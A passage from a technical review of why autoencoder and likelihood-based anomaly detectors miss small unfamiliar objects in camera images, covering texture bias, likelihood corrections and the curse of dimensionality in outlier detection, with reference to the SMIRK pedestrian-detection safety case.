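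The images contained enough information to do better, since a classifier trained on the same dataset recognised which of the five people was present in practically every test image. The classifier could not succeed without that information, but the autoencoder's squared error depended little on it. The squared error may not be the only cause, though. Seck and colleagues also trained a generator, a network that learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. It too learned the background first, and attempts at pedestrians appeared only later.

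Other researchers have used the same tendency. *Xp-GAN* (2021), a system that generates video, trained an ordinary autoencoder on images with small objects, and the autoencoder learned to produce only the background. The system subtracted this background from each frame to find the objects. *SOAR* (2023), a paper on recognising human actions in video, reports that the static background is reconstructed well and the people acting in front of it are reconstructed poorly.

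A network trained to reconstruct images sometimes keeps small objects. Zhang and colleagues tested DreamerV3, which learns to predict what an agent will see next and trains partly by reconstructing images, on a geometric shape placed at random positions in front of changing video backgrounds. A small additional network could read the shape's position from DreamerV3's internal code almost exactly, so the shape was kept at first. Information about the type of shape faded when DreamerV3 had to predict 15 steps ahead without new images. Islam and Huber (2026) add in *TaskSense* that common benchmarks often hide the problem of lost objects, because their backgrounds are static and the important objects fill much of the image. An autoencoder that reproduces objects well on such a benchmark may therefore still lose them in a road scene.

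### What erasure does to the score

Erasing animals did no harm in PARDINUS because every animal was an anomaly. On a road, pedestrians are normal, and an alarm must distinguish them from strange objects. If the autoencoder replaces both a pedestrian and a cone with road, the error at each depends on its contrast with the road, regardless of familiarity. A pedestrian with a contrast of 0.3 has an error of 0.09, while a cone at 0.2 has an error of 0.04. The pedestrian looks more anomalous than the cone, and Δ is negative.

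Distance also affects the score, because the area an object covers in the image falls with the square of its distance. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* uses images of pedestrians 10 to 100 metres away. An erased pedestrian at 20 metres adds 16 times as much to the whole-image score as an erased cone of the same size and contrast at 80 metres. Even if the background were constant, the scores of the two groups would overlap widely.

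If the autoencoder erases small objects, that may explain SMIRK's failure with whole frames better than background variation does. SMIRK's simulated scenery barely changes, so the background score should be unusually stable, and a strange object should still show up fairly clearly in the average. But if the autoencoder had erased pedestrians and shapes alike, their reconstruction errors would have differed very little, which is what the engineers observed. Their remark that the background "dwarfed" the anomalies fits both explanations.

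Looking at the autoencoder's copies would help to decide between averaging the error over a smaller area and retraining the autoencoder. If a copy shows the pedestrian clearly but renders the cone badly, the error map already distinguishes the two, and averaging it over a smaller area should reveal the cone. If both are missing from the copies, averaging the same map only around the object can't tell them apart. The autoencoder must then learn to draw pedestrians, for example by training on crops in which a pedestrian fills most of the input and accounts for most of the loss.

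Another option is to keep the full frame and change the weights in the loss. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) gives a pixel more weight if covering its surroundings changes what the vehicle's or robot's controller does. Islam and Huber train their network to select the regions that matter for control and reconstruct only those. The first method helps engineers check how a system behaves under its existing controller, and the second helps them train a better one. Neither is designed to find unfamiliar objects. Weighting the loss this way could help an autoencoder reconstruct familiar pedestrians, but if the anomaly score used the same weights, an unfamiliar object that the controller ignores would add almost nothing to it.

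If the autoencoder reconstructs the strange object accurately, averaging over a smaller area or changing the weighting doesn't help, because the object's error is already close to zero before averaging.

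## How texture and plain surfaces drive the score

An autoencoder reconstructs some surfaces badly no matter how often they appear in its training images. Foliage, gravel and the edges of shadows produce large errors, while sky, smooth asphalt and painted metal produce small ones. The score therefore varies with the background. A strange object can also lower the score if it is plain and covers a textured background, because Δ, the object's error minus the error of what it hides, can then be negative.

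### Why foliage is harder to copy than asphalt

An autoencoder's code has too few numbers to record the position of every leaf in a hedge. When the network cannot predict a pixel's brightness, it minimises the squared error by outputting the average of the likely values, so the hedge comes out as a smooth green area. The remaining error is the variance of the pixels around that average. If the hedge's pixel brightness has a standard deviation of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error is 0.01 per pixel. Asphalt with a standard deviation of 0.02 leaves an error of 0.0004, which is 25 times smaller. Training on more images of hedges helps little, because each new hedge has its leaves in different places.

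A shadow is smooth inside but has a sharp edge. If the brightness changes by 0.3 at the edge and the reconstruction places the edge one pixel off, every pixel along the edge has a squared error of 0.09.

*AEROBLADE* (2024), which presents a method for recognising computer-generated pictures, also found that reconstruction error in 128-by-128-pixel patches of real photographs rose with the complexity of the patch, and that single-colour areas were the easiest to reconstruct. Its autoencoders come from image generators and handle many kinds of pictures, so the effect is not limited to networks trained on one narrow scene. *Dual-distribution discrepancy with self-supervised refinement for anomaly detection in medical images* (2022) reports that high errors at the boundaries of normal regions cause false alarms.

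### A plain panel in front of a hedge

In an illustrative example, a plain grey panel covers 4,000 pixels of a 752 by 480 frame. The autoencoder has never been trained on such a panel and gets its brightness wrong by 0.05, which adds 0.0025 to each pixel's squared error. The panel's slight unevenness adds another 0.0001, for a total of 0.0026 per pixel.

| Background behind the panel | Error of the background | Error of the panel | Δ | Change in the whole-image score |
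|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 0.0100 | 0.0026 | −0.0074 | −0.000082 |
| Asphalt | 0.0004 | 0.0026 | +0.0022 | +0.000024 |

In front of the hedge, the panel makes the frame look more normal. With a standard deviation of 0.0003 for normal frames' scores, the AUROC is 0.42, slightly worse than chance. The autoencoder's error on the panel's brightness would have to double, to about 0.10, before the panel raised the score.

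Cropping makes this worse, because removing the dilution magnifies Δ whether it is positive or negative. If the panel fills 70% of a crop and the hedge fills the rest, the score is 0.0052 lower than for a crop of hedge alone. The scores of normal crops have a standard deviation of 0.0015, so this is a shift of 3.5 standard deviations in the wrong direction, and the AUROC falls below 0.01.

This may have mildly affected the results for SMIRK's crops. Its cylinders are plain, so they are easier to copy than a detailed pedestrian, which would help explain why the errors for cylinders and pedestrians overlapped at close range. If the simulated construction worker wears the usual reflective stripes, their sharp edges would raise its error even if the figure were not novel.

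### Swapping the normal and the anomalous images

A simple way to find such a bias is to train two autoencoders, each on the images that serve as anomalies for the other. Finke, Krämer and colleagues did this in *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics* (2021), using images of jets, the sprays of particles from a collision. Jets from light quarks and gluons mostly form one bright spot, while jets from top quarks have three clusters and more non-zero pixels. Each autoencoder was trained on 100,000 jets of one kind and compressed each 40-by-40-pixel image to 32 numbers.

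The autoencoder trained on simple jets detected top jets with an AUROC of 0.912. The one trained on top jets detected simple jets with an AUROC of only 0.365, so it usually gave the unfamiliar jets the lower error. It did reconstruct top jets better, and simple jets worse, than the other autoencoder did, but the difference in complexity affected the error more than the training did.

Finke and colleagues then brightened the dim pixels by taking the fourth root of every value. The two AUROCs became 0.744 and 0.686, which made the detector look balanced, but the change had largely reversed the bias instead of teaching the network what top jets look like. None of the autoencoders trained on top jets with ordinary squared error did better than flagging images with few non-zero pixels.

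Jet images are mostly black, so these numbers do not transfer to road scenes, but the same test can be used there. Finding a textured object on an empty road is weak evidence that a detector works unless it also finds a plain object in a cluttered street.

### Brightness and contrast in brain scans

In medical imaging, researchers train an autoencoder on healthy scans and use its error map to locate tumours and other lesions. Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, tested which lesions this method can find. They used 800 magnetic resonance scans of healthy brains and kept 40% of them for testing. In the middle slice of each test scan, they replaced a disc of radius 20 pixels with a uniform brightness between 0 and 1.

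One experiment simulated an autoencoder that removes the disc perfectly but blurs the rest of the image. Average precision measures how well the map ranks the disc's pixels above all others. Even slight blurring sharply reduced it when the disc's brightness was between about 0.2 and 0.6. Brain tissue in these scans has an average brightness of 0.446. A disc of similar brightness differs little from the tissue it replaces, so it produces smaller errors than the blurred edges elsewhere. Average precision also dipped for real autoencoders at a disc brightness of about 0.4.

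In another test, Meissen and colleagues shuffled the pixels inside the disc, which destroys the structure of the tissue but keeps its average brightness. Detection was about as poor as for a uniform disc with a brightness of 0.44. The texture of the anomaly thus made almost no difference, even though edges in the normal tissue hid the anomaly. Unlike the panel in front of the hedge, the disc could not lower the error by being easy to copy, because the copy in this simulation always showed healthy tissue.

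Meissen and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which they used no network. They adjusted the contrast of each scan and treated bright pixels as anomalous. This method beat most of the learned methods on several benchmarks, and they concluded that the learned methods mainly detected white objects.

Newer evidence is less negative. In *MIRTO* (2026), a test protocol for lesion detection, all the learned methods beat a threshold on the brightness of their input scans. The methods based on reconstruction error beat it by 0.28 to 0.46 on the Dice score, which measures the overlap between marked and true lesions from 0 to 1. Lesion size almost completely separated the detected lesions from the missed ones, but contrast did not. However, the brightness of a second type of scan, which the networks never received, ranked the points within each patient better than reconstruction error did.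 *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025), a review of eight years of such research, still lists low contrast, diffuse outlines and preserved texture among the conditions in which error maps discriminate poorly.

These scans are greyscale. Meissen and colleagues expect the problem to be smaller in colour images, because the method has worked well for defects in industrial products, but colour would not help it detect a grey object on grey asphalt.

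### When the background dominates a likelihood

Some generative models score an image by assigning it a likelihood p(x) instead of reconstructing it. This probability density is high for images that are typical under the model, so an engineer can flag images with low values. These models make a similar mistake, and researchers have studied its causes in more detail than they have for autoencoders.

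Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide the pixels of an image into a background part x_B and a part x_S that carries the meaning, such as the object. If the two parts are independent, their likelihoods multiply and the logarithms add up:

log p(x) = log p(x_B) + log p(x_S)

A strange object mainly affects the second term, but the first can dominate the sum. Ren and colleagues trained PixelCNN++, a model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes. When tested, the model gave handwritten digits higher likelihoods than clothes, with an AUROC of 0.089. Digit images contain more black background, which is easy to predict, and the share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-likelihood.

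To remove the background term, Ren and colleagues trained a second model on the same pictures after replacing randomly chosen pixels, usually 10% to 20% of them, with random values. This destroys much of an object's shape but keeps the general statistics of the background. The new score is the log-likelihood ratio

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is the background model. If both models predict the background equally well, its terms cancel and only log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S) remains. A low ratio marks an outlier.

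The AUROC for digits rose from 0.089 to 0.994. It rose from 0.095 to 0.930 for a model trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and tested on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). It rose less for DNA from unknown bacteria, from 0.626 to 0.755.

Ren and colleagues tuned the method with outliers different from those in the test. Their assumptions also suit clothes on a black background better than roads. Random pixel changes would damage the fine texture of a hedge as well as the shape of an object, so the two models would probably not predict the hedge equally well, and its terms would not cancel.

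### Measuring complexity with a file compressor

*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) traces the mistake to the complexity of the whole image. The researchers averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image had a single colour. As the images became simpler, a model trained on CIFAR-10 gave them higher likelihoods, although none of them resembled a photograph from the training set.

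They then measured complexity by the size of the losslessly compressed image, for example as a PNG file. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between this size and the log-likelihood was below −0.9 across all their datasets. File size alone would therefore have detected outliers about as well, or as badly, as the models did. Their corrected score subtracts the compressed size L(x) from the negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per pixel value:

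S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

A high S means the general-purpose compressor describes the image well compared with the trained model, which suggests an outlier. The score is also a likelihood ratio, with the compressor as the background model, and it needs no second round of training.

Correcting for image complexity raised the AUROC of Glow, a model that converts images into codes and back without loss, from 0.083 to 0.950 for SVHN and from 0.609 to 0.931 for traffic signs. The correction helped less with CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10. Glow's AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736, but that of PixelCNN++ rose only from 0.526 to 0.535. When normal and unfamiliar images are about equally complex, the correction has little bias to remove, and a model that does not separate them by content still fails.

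### Whether complexity is the whole explanation

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, tested both corrections in each direction, much as Finke and colleagues did with jets. All the scores in this table come from models of the same type as Glow:

| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood alone | Complexity subtracted | Likelihood ratio | Likelihood and dimension |
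|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.299 | 0.936 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 | 0.987 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.666 | 0.951 |
| MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

Both corrections improved detection when the unfamiliar images were simpler than the familiar ones and worsened it when they were more complex. The likelihood ratio did much worse on SVHN than in the experiment by Ren and colleagues, perhaps because they used a different type of model.

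The last column follows from Kamkari and colleagues' explanation. Probability is density multiplied by volume, so a region can have a high density but a low probability if its volume is small. For example, a density of 1,000 over an interval one millionth wide gives a probability of 0.001. Simple images can vary in fewer directions than complex ones, so a model can give them a high density in a region of almost no volume. Kamkari and colleagues estimate this number of directions, called the local intrinsic dimension, and flag an image if either its likelihood or its dimension is low.

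In its review of the debate, *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) mentions another explanation, that the models fit their training data badly. Kamkari and colleagues object that a model trained on Fashion-MNIST gave lower likelihoods to pictures it had generated than to the digits. A poor fit cannot explain those low values, because the pictures came from the model itself.

Another problem, raised by Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, is that a likelihood depends on how the image is encoded. Converting 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness changed their scores by 0.18 to 1.76 bits per pixel value. The average gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in an earlier study was only 1.07 bits. In theory, a ratio of two likelihoods avoids the problem, but Dauncey and colleagues point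 out that the random pixel changes used by Ren and colleagues bring it back because those changes also depend on the encoding.

The most recent analysis of the role of complexity comes from Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. They start from an identity that an earlier paper derived. Let P be the distribution of normal images, Q that of unfamiliar ones, and P_θ the model. The average log-likelihood of normal images minus that of unfamiliar ones is

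KL(Q‖P_θ) − KL(P‖P_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

The entropy H measures how unpredictable the images are, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how poorly the model fits them. Complexity and unfamiliarity are therefore separate terms, so the model can fit unfamiliar images very poorly and still assign them a higher average log-likelihood than familiar ones if their entropy is low enough.

Kim and Yoon tested this by adding faint random noise to SVHN images, which raises their entropy without changing what they show. The AUROC rose from very low to nearly 1 once the noise's standard deviation reached about 0.01. They conclude that entropy determines the ranking more than content does in the cases they tested. This supports Serrà and colleagues' explanation of the cause, but their correction still lowers the AUROC for complex outliers in Kamkari and colleagues' table.

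### What carries over to squared error

Squared error is a likelihood only under a particular noise model, as Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2022), in *ARES*, explain. Suppose the differences between an image and its copy are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1 at every pixel of every image. Then

−log p(x | z) = ½ Σ (x_j − x̂_j)² + constant

and both scores rank images in the same order. Even then, this is the likelihood of the image given its code z. The full likelihood also depends on how probable the code is, which the reconstruction error ignores.

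The assumption of equal variance fails even for handwritten digits. Goodge and colleagues trained an autoencoder on all ten digits and found that an error of 0.06 would be high for a 1 but low for a 2. In the earlier road example, the hedge and the asphalt differ by a factor of 25.

Autoencoders also have the bias towards simple images, as the jets show, and their scores also depend on how the pixels are encoded, since taking the fourth root of the pixel values nearly doubled one of the AUROCs. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) suggests one reason for the shared bias. Small random changes to the codes of a Glow model produced larger squared errors in complex images than in simple ones, so an equally imprecise code probably gives an autoencoder a larger reconstruction error on a hedge than on a panel.

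The size of the failure varies between methods. Kamkari and colleagues scored images by how well a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, could reconstruct them. This gave an AUROC of 0.876 for SVHN, compared with 0.064 for the same model's likelihood. They compared images using features from another trained network instead of raw pixels, which probably helped. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) warn in *DUO* that diffusion models can still reconstruct unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones, or better.

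Serrà and colleagues' formula does not carry over directly either. A mean squared error is not a number of bits, so subtracting a file size from it has no clear meaning. Other corrections work with the error itself:

- *Dual-distribution discrepancy* uses an autoencoder that also predicts the variance of the error at each pixel, and divides by it. If the network predicts 0.01 for the hedge and 0.0001 for the panel, their errors of 0.01 and 0.0026 become 1 and 26, and the panel stands out. If it predicts 0.01 for the panel as well, because it has never been trained on one, the panel's value is 0.26 and it stays hidden.
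- Goodge and colleagues compare each image with the training images whose codes are closest, and subtract the median of their errors. This prevents false alarms for frames full of foliage. But a panel that lowers the error gets a negative score, so a detector that flags only high scores still misses it.
- *Anomaly Detection By Autoencoder Based On Weighted Frequency Domain Loss* (2021) changes the training so that the autoencoder reproduces edges and fine textures more accurately. This lowers the error of the hedge, but an autoencoder that copies fine detail well may also copy the strange object.

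A detector could flag unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. Dauncey and colleagues describe such a test for likelihoods. In the crop example, the panel's score is 3.5 standard deviations below normal, so a test like this would catch it. It would also flag ordinary crops of sky or smooth asphalt, unless the engineer first corrected for how easy they are to copy.

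## What outlier detection surveys mean by the curse of dimensionality

SMIRK's engineers cited *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data* (Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel, 2012) on the curse of dimensionality. The survey criticizes the indiscriminate use of the term for separate difficulties: distances can become nearly equal, irrelevant attributes can hide relevant ones, and computations can take too long.

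The phrase "curse of dimensionality" goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman, who wrote in 1961 of "a malediction that has plagued the scientist from earliest days". Zimek (2011), in *Data Mining and the 'Curse of Dimensionality'*, explains that Bellman was writing about optimisation, where the effort needed to find the best solution grows exponentially with the number of variables. Three variables with ten possible values each have 1,000 combinations, and 100 such variables have 10¹⁰⁰. Zimek calls the modern term "one buzzword for many problems".

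Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel also gave a conference tutorial in 2012, *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, which follows the survey closely. It covers detectors that need no labelled outliers and work on points described by lists of numbers. Many score a point by its distance to its k nearest neighbours. The local outlier factor (LOF) instead compares the density around a point's neighbours with the density around the point itself. LOF is close to 1 for an ordinary point and higher for an isolated one.

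### When distances become nearly equal

The best-known part of the curse is distance concentration. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?*, proved a theorem about it, which the tutorial restates. Let ‖X_d‖ be the length of a random point with d dimensions, and let Dmin and Dmax be the distances from a query point to its nearest and farthest neighbours. If

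var(‖X_d‖ / E[‖X_d‖]) → 0 as d → ∞

then

(Dmax − Dmin) / Dmin → 0

If the lengths vary less and less relative to their average as the number of dimensions grows, the farthest point ends up hardly farther away than the nearest.

Independent dimensions satisfy this assumption. If every value is random between 0 and 1, the average distance between two points is about 0.41√d, while the standard deviation stays near 0.24 for any large d. The standard deviation is therefore about 19% of the average in 10 dimensions and 2% in 1,000. Among 100,000 such points in 1,000 dimensions, a typical point's farthest neighbour is about a sixth farther away than its nearest, compared with several times farther in 10 dimensions.

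Beyer and colleagues stress that their conditions are much broader than independent, identically distributed dimensions, and they observed the effect with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions. But the conditions do not always hold. In *When Is 'Nearest Neighbor' Meaningful: A Converse Theorem and Implications*, Durrant and Kabán proved the converse of their theorem and applied it to linear latent variable models, in which a few hidden factors influence many dimensions. If a single factor scales all of a point's values together, vector lengths vary by the same percentage regardless of the number of dimensions, so the distances do not concentrate.

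The number of recorded values can therefore overstate the problem. In his thesis, *Generalized and Efficient Outlier Detection for Spatial, Temporal, and High-Dimensional Data Mining* (2013), Schubert, who co-wrote the survey, gives the example of a data set that records the same number twice. Every distance becomes √2 times as large, but no comparison between distances changes. Schubert expects concentration to depend on the intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of variables needed to represent the data, rather than the number of values stored. He adds that intrinsic dimensionality is hard to measure in practice, and that a low value does not help a method that searches every combination of the original dimensions.

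Another objection is that the points may come from more than one source. *Density-Based Indexing for Approximate Nearest-Neighbor Queries* (Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger, 1998) challenges the argument that nearest neighbours are meaningless in high dimensions. According to the tutorial's summary, if the distance between two clusters dominates the distances within each, a point's near neighbours belong to its own cluster and its far neighbours belong to the other.

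For example, suppose two clusters have normally distributed values with a standard deviation of σ in every dimension, and their centres differ by σ in every dimension. Points from different clusters are on average about 22% farther apart than points from the same cluster, whatever the number of dimensions. The standard deviation of distances within a cluster is about 22% of their average in 10 dimensions, but only 2.2% in 1,000. The difference between the two average distances therefore grows from about one standard deviation to about ten, even as the distances within each cluster concentrate.

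### An outlier with more and more dimensions

Zimek and colleagues simulated the same effect for a single outlier. They drew 100,000 random points in up to 1,000 dimensions, first from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 and then from a normal distribution. Without an outlier, the distances and the detectors' scores concentrated as the theorem predicts.

They then added a point with the value 0.9 in every dimension to the uniform data, or a point two standard deviations above the mean in every dimension to the normal data. Neither value is unusual in one dimension, but the point stood out more clearly as the number of dimensions grew. In Schubert's version, with 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, the outlier was farther from its nearest neighbour than any two ordinary points were from each other.

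In another experiment, Zimek and colleagues kept the number of dimensions at 100 and varied how many were relevant. The outlier had unusual values only in the relevant dimensions. In the rest, its values were random, like those of any other point. When few dimensions were relevant, the outlier's LOF score fell among those of the ordinary points.

A simpler score than LOF, the average squared distance from a point to all the others, shows why. In the uniform data, each relevant dimension raises the outlier's score by about 0.077, and each dimension adds random variation with a standard deviation of about 0.075. The two are almost equal, so by the k/√D rule for independent pixel errors, an outlier with m relevant dimensions out of d stands out by roughly m/√d standard deviations:

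| Dimensions | Relevant dimensions | Separation in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.16 |

The separation grows with √d if every dimension is relevant, but if the number of relevant dimensions stays at five, each added dimension contributes only noise.

Zimek and colleagues conclude that concentration in itself is "not the main problem", since additional dimensions can add information. Schubert describes the question as one of signal to noise. He measured distances in artificial data with 100 clusters and up to 640 dimensions. The distances concentrated both when all dimensions distinguished the clusters and when only ten did, so one cannot tell from concentration alone whether the dimensions are useful.

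### The eight problems

The tutorial divides the curse into eight problems for outlier detection:

1. Concentrated scores: when dimensions are independent and similarly distributed, distances crowd around one value, which causes numerical trouble and makes a detector's settings hard to choose.
2. Noise attributes: a large share of irrelevant dimensions can hide a difference in the relevant ones.
3. Reference sets: a detector that compares a point with its neighbours needs the right subspace to find them, but it also needs the right neighbours to find the subspace.
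4. Bias of scores: distances grow with the number of dimensions, so a point can score higher in a subspace of 50 dimensions than in one of five without being more unusual.
5. Contrast and thresholds: the scores can rank points correctly while being almost identical, which leaves no obvious place for a threshold.
6. Exponential search space: d dimensions have 2^d subsets, which is more than 10³⁰ for 100 dimensions.
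7. Data snooping: anyone who tries enough subspaces will find one in which a perfectly ordinary point looks like an outlier.
8. Hubness: a few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of very many others, while "antihubs" are neighbours of almost none, so a distance-based detector may flag an antihub that is not unusual.

Hubness is more disputed than the other problems. Zimek and colleagues cite work suggesting that it does not always appear in high-dimensional data and can also occur in low-dimensional data.

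The risk of data snooping grows with the number of dimensions. A normally distributed value has a 99.73% chance of lying within three standard deviations of its mean. For d independent dimensions, the chance that a point lies within this range in all of them is 0.9973^d, which is 97% for 10 dimensions, 76% for 100 and about 7% for 1,000. An ordinary point in 1,000 dimensions therefore has about a 93% chance of looking like an outlier in at least one.

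Schubert uses this calculation to correct an earlier claim that in high-dimensional data every point is an almost equally good outlier. It shows only that most points are extreme in at least one dimension, not that their overall scores are equal. With 1,000 independent dimensions, raising the limit to about 4.7 standard deviations in each would restore the original false-alarm rate of 0.27% per point, but a real deviation of four standard deviations in a single dimension would no longer count. Zimek and colleagues recommend proper statistical tests, for example on a few candidate subspaces chosen before looking at the point in question.

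### Searching for outliers in subspaces

If only a few dimensions are relevant to an outlier, a detector can look for it in those dimensions alone, which is called subspace outlier detection. *High-Dimensional Outlier Detection*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with thousands of mechanical tests on an aircraft. A fault may affect only a few results, and the harmless variation in the others hides it. Another aircraft may have a fault that affects different tests, so no fixed selection of tests works for both.

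Finding the right subspace is harder for outliers than for clusters. *Clustering High-dimensional Data*, a 2026 conference tutorial, describes the usual search for clusters, which finds dense regions in each dimension separately and combines them into subspaces of two dimensions, then three, and so on. The search can discard sparse regions because adding a dimension never makes them dense. Zimek and colleagues know of no useful criterion for outliers that allows the same shortcut.

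The textbook chapter's example is a 20-year-old with Alzheimer's disease. Many people in the data are 20, and a fair number have the disease, so neither dimension alone shows that the combination is extremely rare.

The first subspace detector, which Aggarwal and Yu published in 2001, looks for these rare combinations directly. It divides each dimension into φ ranges that each hold a fraction f = 1/φ of the N points. If the dimensions are independent, a cell made from one range in each of k dimensions should contain Nfᵏ points. The detector compares this with the actual number n:

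S = (n − Nfᵏ) / √(Nfᵏ(1 − fᵏ))

A strongly negative S marks a cell with unexpectedly few points, and the detector reports those points as outliers. It cannot check every cell, so it searches for these cells with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and modifies the best candidates found so far.

With 10,000 points and ten ranges per dimension, a cell in three dimensions should contain 10 points. If it contains only one, S is about −2.8. In four dimensions the expected number falls to one, so even an empty cell has an S of only −1. Zimek and colleagues point out that the method therefore works only for small k, and that the search has no statistical safeguard against finding sparse cells by chance.

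Later methods avoid searching for rare cells:

- Subspace outlier degree (SOD) gives each point a set of similar points as a reference. It keeps the dimensions in which these reference points vary little, measures how far the point is from their average in those dimensions, and divides by the number of dimensions.
- High contrast subspaces (HiCS) looks for groups of dimensions that depend on one another. It would notice that the disease is much rarer among people under 30 than in the whole population. It then computes LOF in each of these subspaces and averages the results.
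- Feature bagging runs a detector on many random subsets, each with at least half of the dimensions, and combines the scores.
- An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values of random dimensions until each point is alone. Outliers usually need fewer splits.

The textbook chapter criticises SOD for examining dimensions one at a time, which would miss the young Alzheimer's patient, and for relying on a single subspace for each point. No later step corrects a wrong choice of subspace. The chapter favours methods that combine many subspaces, even randomly chosen ones.

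Choosing dimensions at random has limits when very few of them are relevant. Suppose that three of 100 dimensions are relevant and each random subset contains 50. The chance that a subset includes all three is about 12%, so it takes 36 subsets to have a 99% chance that at least one does. That subset also contains 47 irrelevant dimensions, so by the m/√d rule the separation rises only from 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. A subset of just the three relevant dimensions would give 1.7. According to the chapter, feature bagging has nevertheless outperformed detectors that use all dimensions on many real data sets.

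### Why principal components can fail

A simpler approach is to reduce the number of dimensions once, for all points. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data as a whole vary most, and engineers often keep only those. Zimek and colleagues warn that such a global reduction is likely to fail when different outliers deviate in different subspaces. If nearly all points have similar values along a direction, the variance along it is small, so PCA may discard that direction even if one point stands out in it.

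PCA can still help if the detector uses the small-variance directions too. According to the textbook chapter, it works well when all normal points lie near one line or plane and outliers lie off it. One score keeps every direction e_j and divides the squared deviation from the mean μ by the variance λ_j in that direction:

score(x) = Σ ((x − μ) · e_j)² / λ_j

A small deviation then counts heavily in directions where the data hardly vary. By contrast, detectors that keep only the small-variance directions miss points that lie far out along a direction of large variance.

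A single set of directions is not enough if the data contain several patterns. Suppose half the points lie close to a rising diagonal line and half close to a falling one, and the lines cross in the middle. The points as a whole vary equally in all directions, so PCA cannot single out any direction. A point directly above the crossing can be far from both lines but at an ordinary distance from the centre, so it gets an ordinary score. Fitting PCA separately to each line would show that the point is an outlier, but this requires first working out which points belong to which line, which is again the problem of choosing reference sets.

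### What later work keeps and changes

The textbook chapter agrees that irrelevant dimensions mask outliers but disputes that this was a new insight. It rejects a claim in a "recent survey", apparently the one by Zimek and colleagues, that earlier work had considered only concentration. It says the first paper on subspace outliers had already described how noisy dimensions average out an outlier's deviations. The chapter also gives concentration more weight, because it tends to occur together with irrelevant dimensions, and considers an outlier that deviates in every dimension too easy to be interesting. The disagreement is mostly about credit and emphasis, since both accounts imply that an outlier with a fixed number of relevant dimensions becomes harder to find as irrelevant ones are added.

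According to the chapter, outlier detection remains unsolved when data has thousands of dimensions, many of them weakly relevant to an outlier and even more of them irrelevant. A small subspace then captures too little of the deviation, and the full set of dimensions contains too much noise.

Angiulli (2019), in *CFOF*, proved that LOF scores and scores based on nearest-neighbour distances concentrate. The speed of concentration is inversely proportional to the square root of the data's kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, so scores concentrate half as fast when the kurtosis is four times as high. Angiulli also proposed an alternative score designed to avoid concentration.

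More recent methods develop both parts of the 2012 argument. *DOD* (Lee and Jeon, 2025) uses the regular geometry of high-dimensional space to find outliers, so additional dimensions help. One of its methods is a test that compares the data with randomly rotated versions and assumes no particular distribution. Lee and Jeon found that their methods balanced detections and false alarms better than existing methods in simulations and on real data.

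*Adversarial Subspace Generation for Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (2025) also searches for subspaces, and includes images among the data that need this search. It argues that one low-dimensional subspace may not be enough to describe a data set, and supports combining detectors that each work in a different subspace. Earlier methods chose subspaces by random sampling or statistical tests, while this one generates them with an adversarial technique from deep learning.

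Searching for subspaces still takes a lot of computation. *Clustering High-dimensional Data* (2026) puts the practical limit for finding clusters in subspaces at about 100 dimensions. For methods that select from the original dimensions, the worst-case running time still grows exponentially. Methods that allow subspaces in any direction avoid selecting individual dimensions, but on a high-dimensional image data set, one of them, Sub-K-Means, produced no better clusters than ordinary k-means, which uses all dimensions equally.

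## Whether the surveys' account fits camera images

In the terms of outlier detection surveys, a dog on an otherwise ordinary road deviates in a few relevant attributes and looks normal in a great many irrelevant ones. Applied to the whole-image score, the surveys' account becomes a short argument:

1. The whole-image score uses all dimensions equally.
2. For an object anomaly, the background pixels are irrelevant attributes.
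3. Many irrelevant attributes mask a few relevant ones.
4. So the score cannot separate small outliers from normal frames.

Like SMIRK's engineers, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) apply this reasoning to images. In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, they write that in high-dimensional inputs real outliers become indistinguishable from noise in irrelevant dimensions. But they make this criticism of conventional detectors, and count autoencoders among the newer methods meant to cope with such inputs. They tested detectors on unfamiliar levels of a video game, using frames of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 values. In at least one run, their autoencoder caught more than 40% of the unfamiliar frames without a false alarm. A new level probably changes much of the frame, so this result is little evidence of how well autoencoders detect small objects.

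### Equal weights but unequal influence

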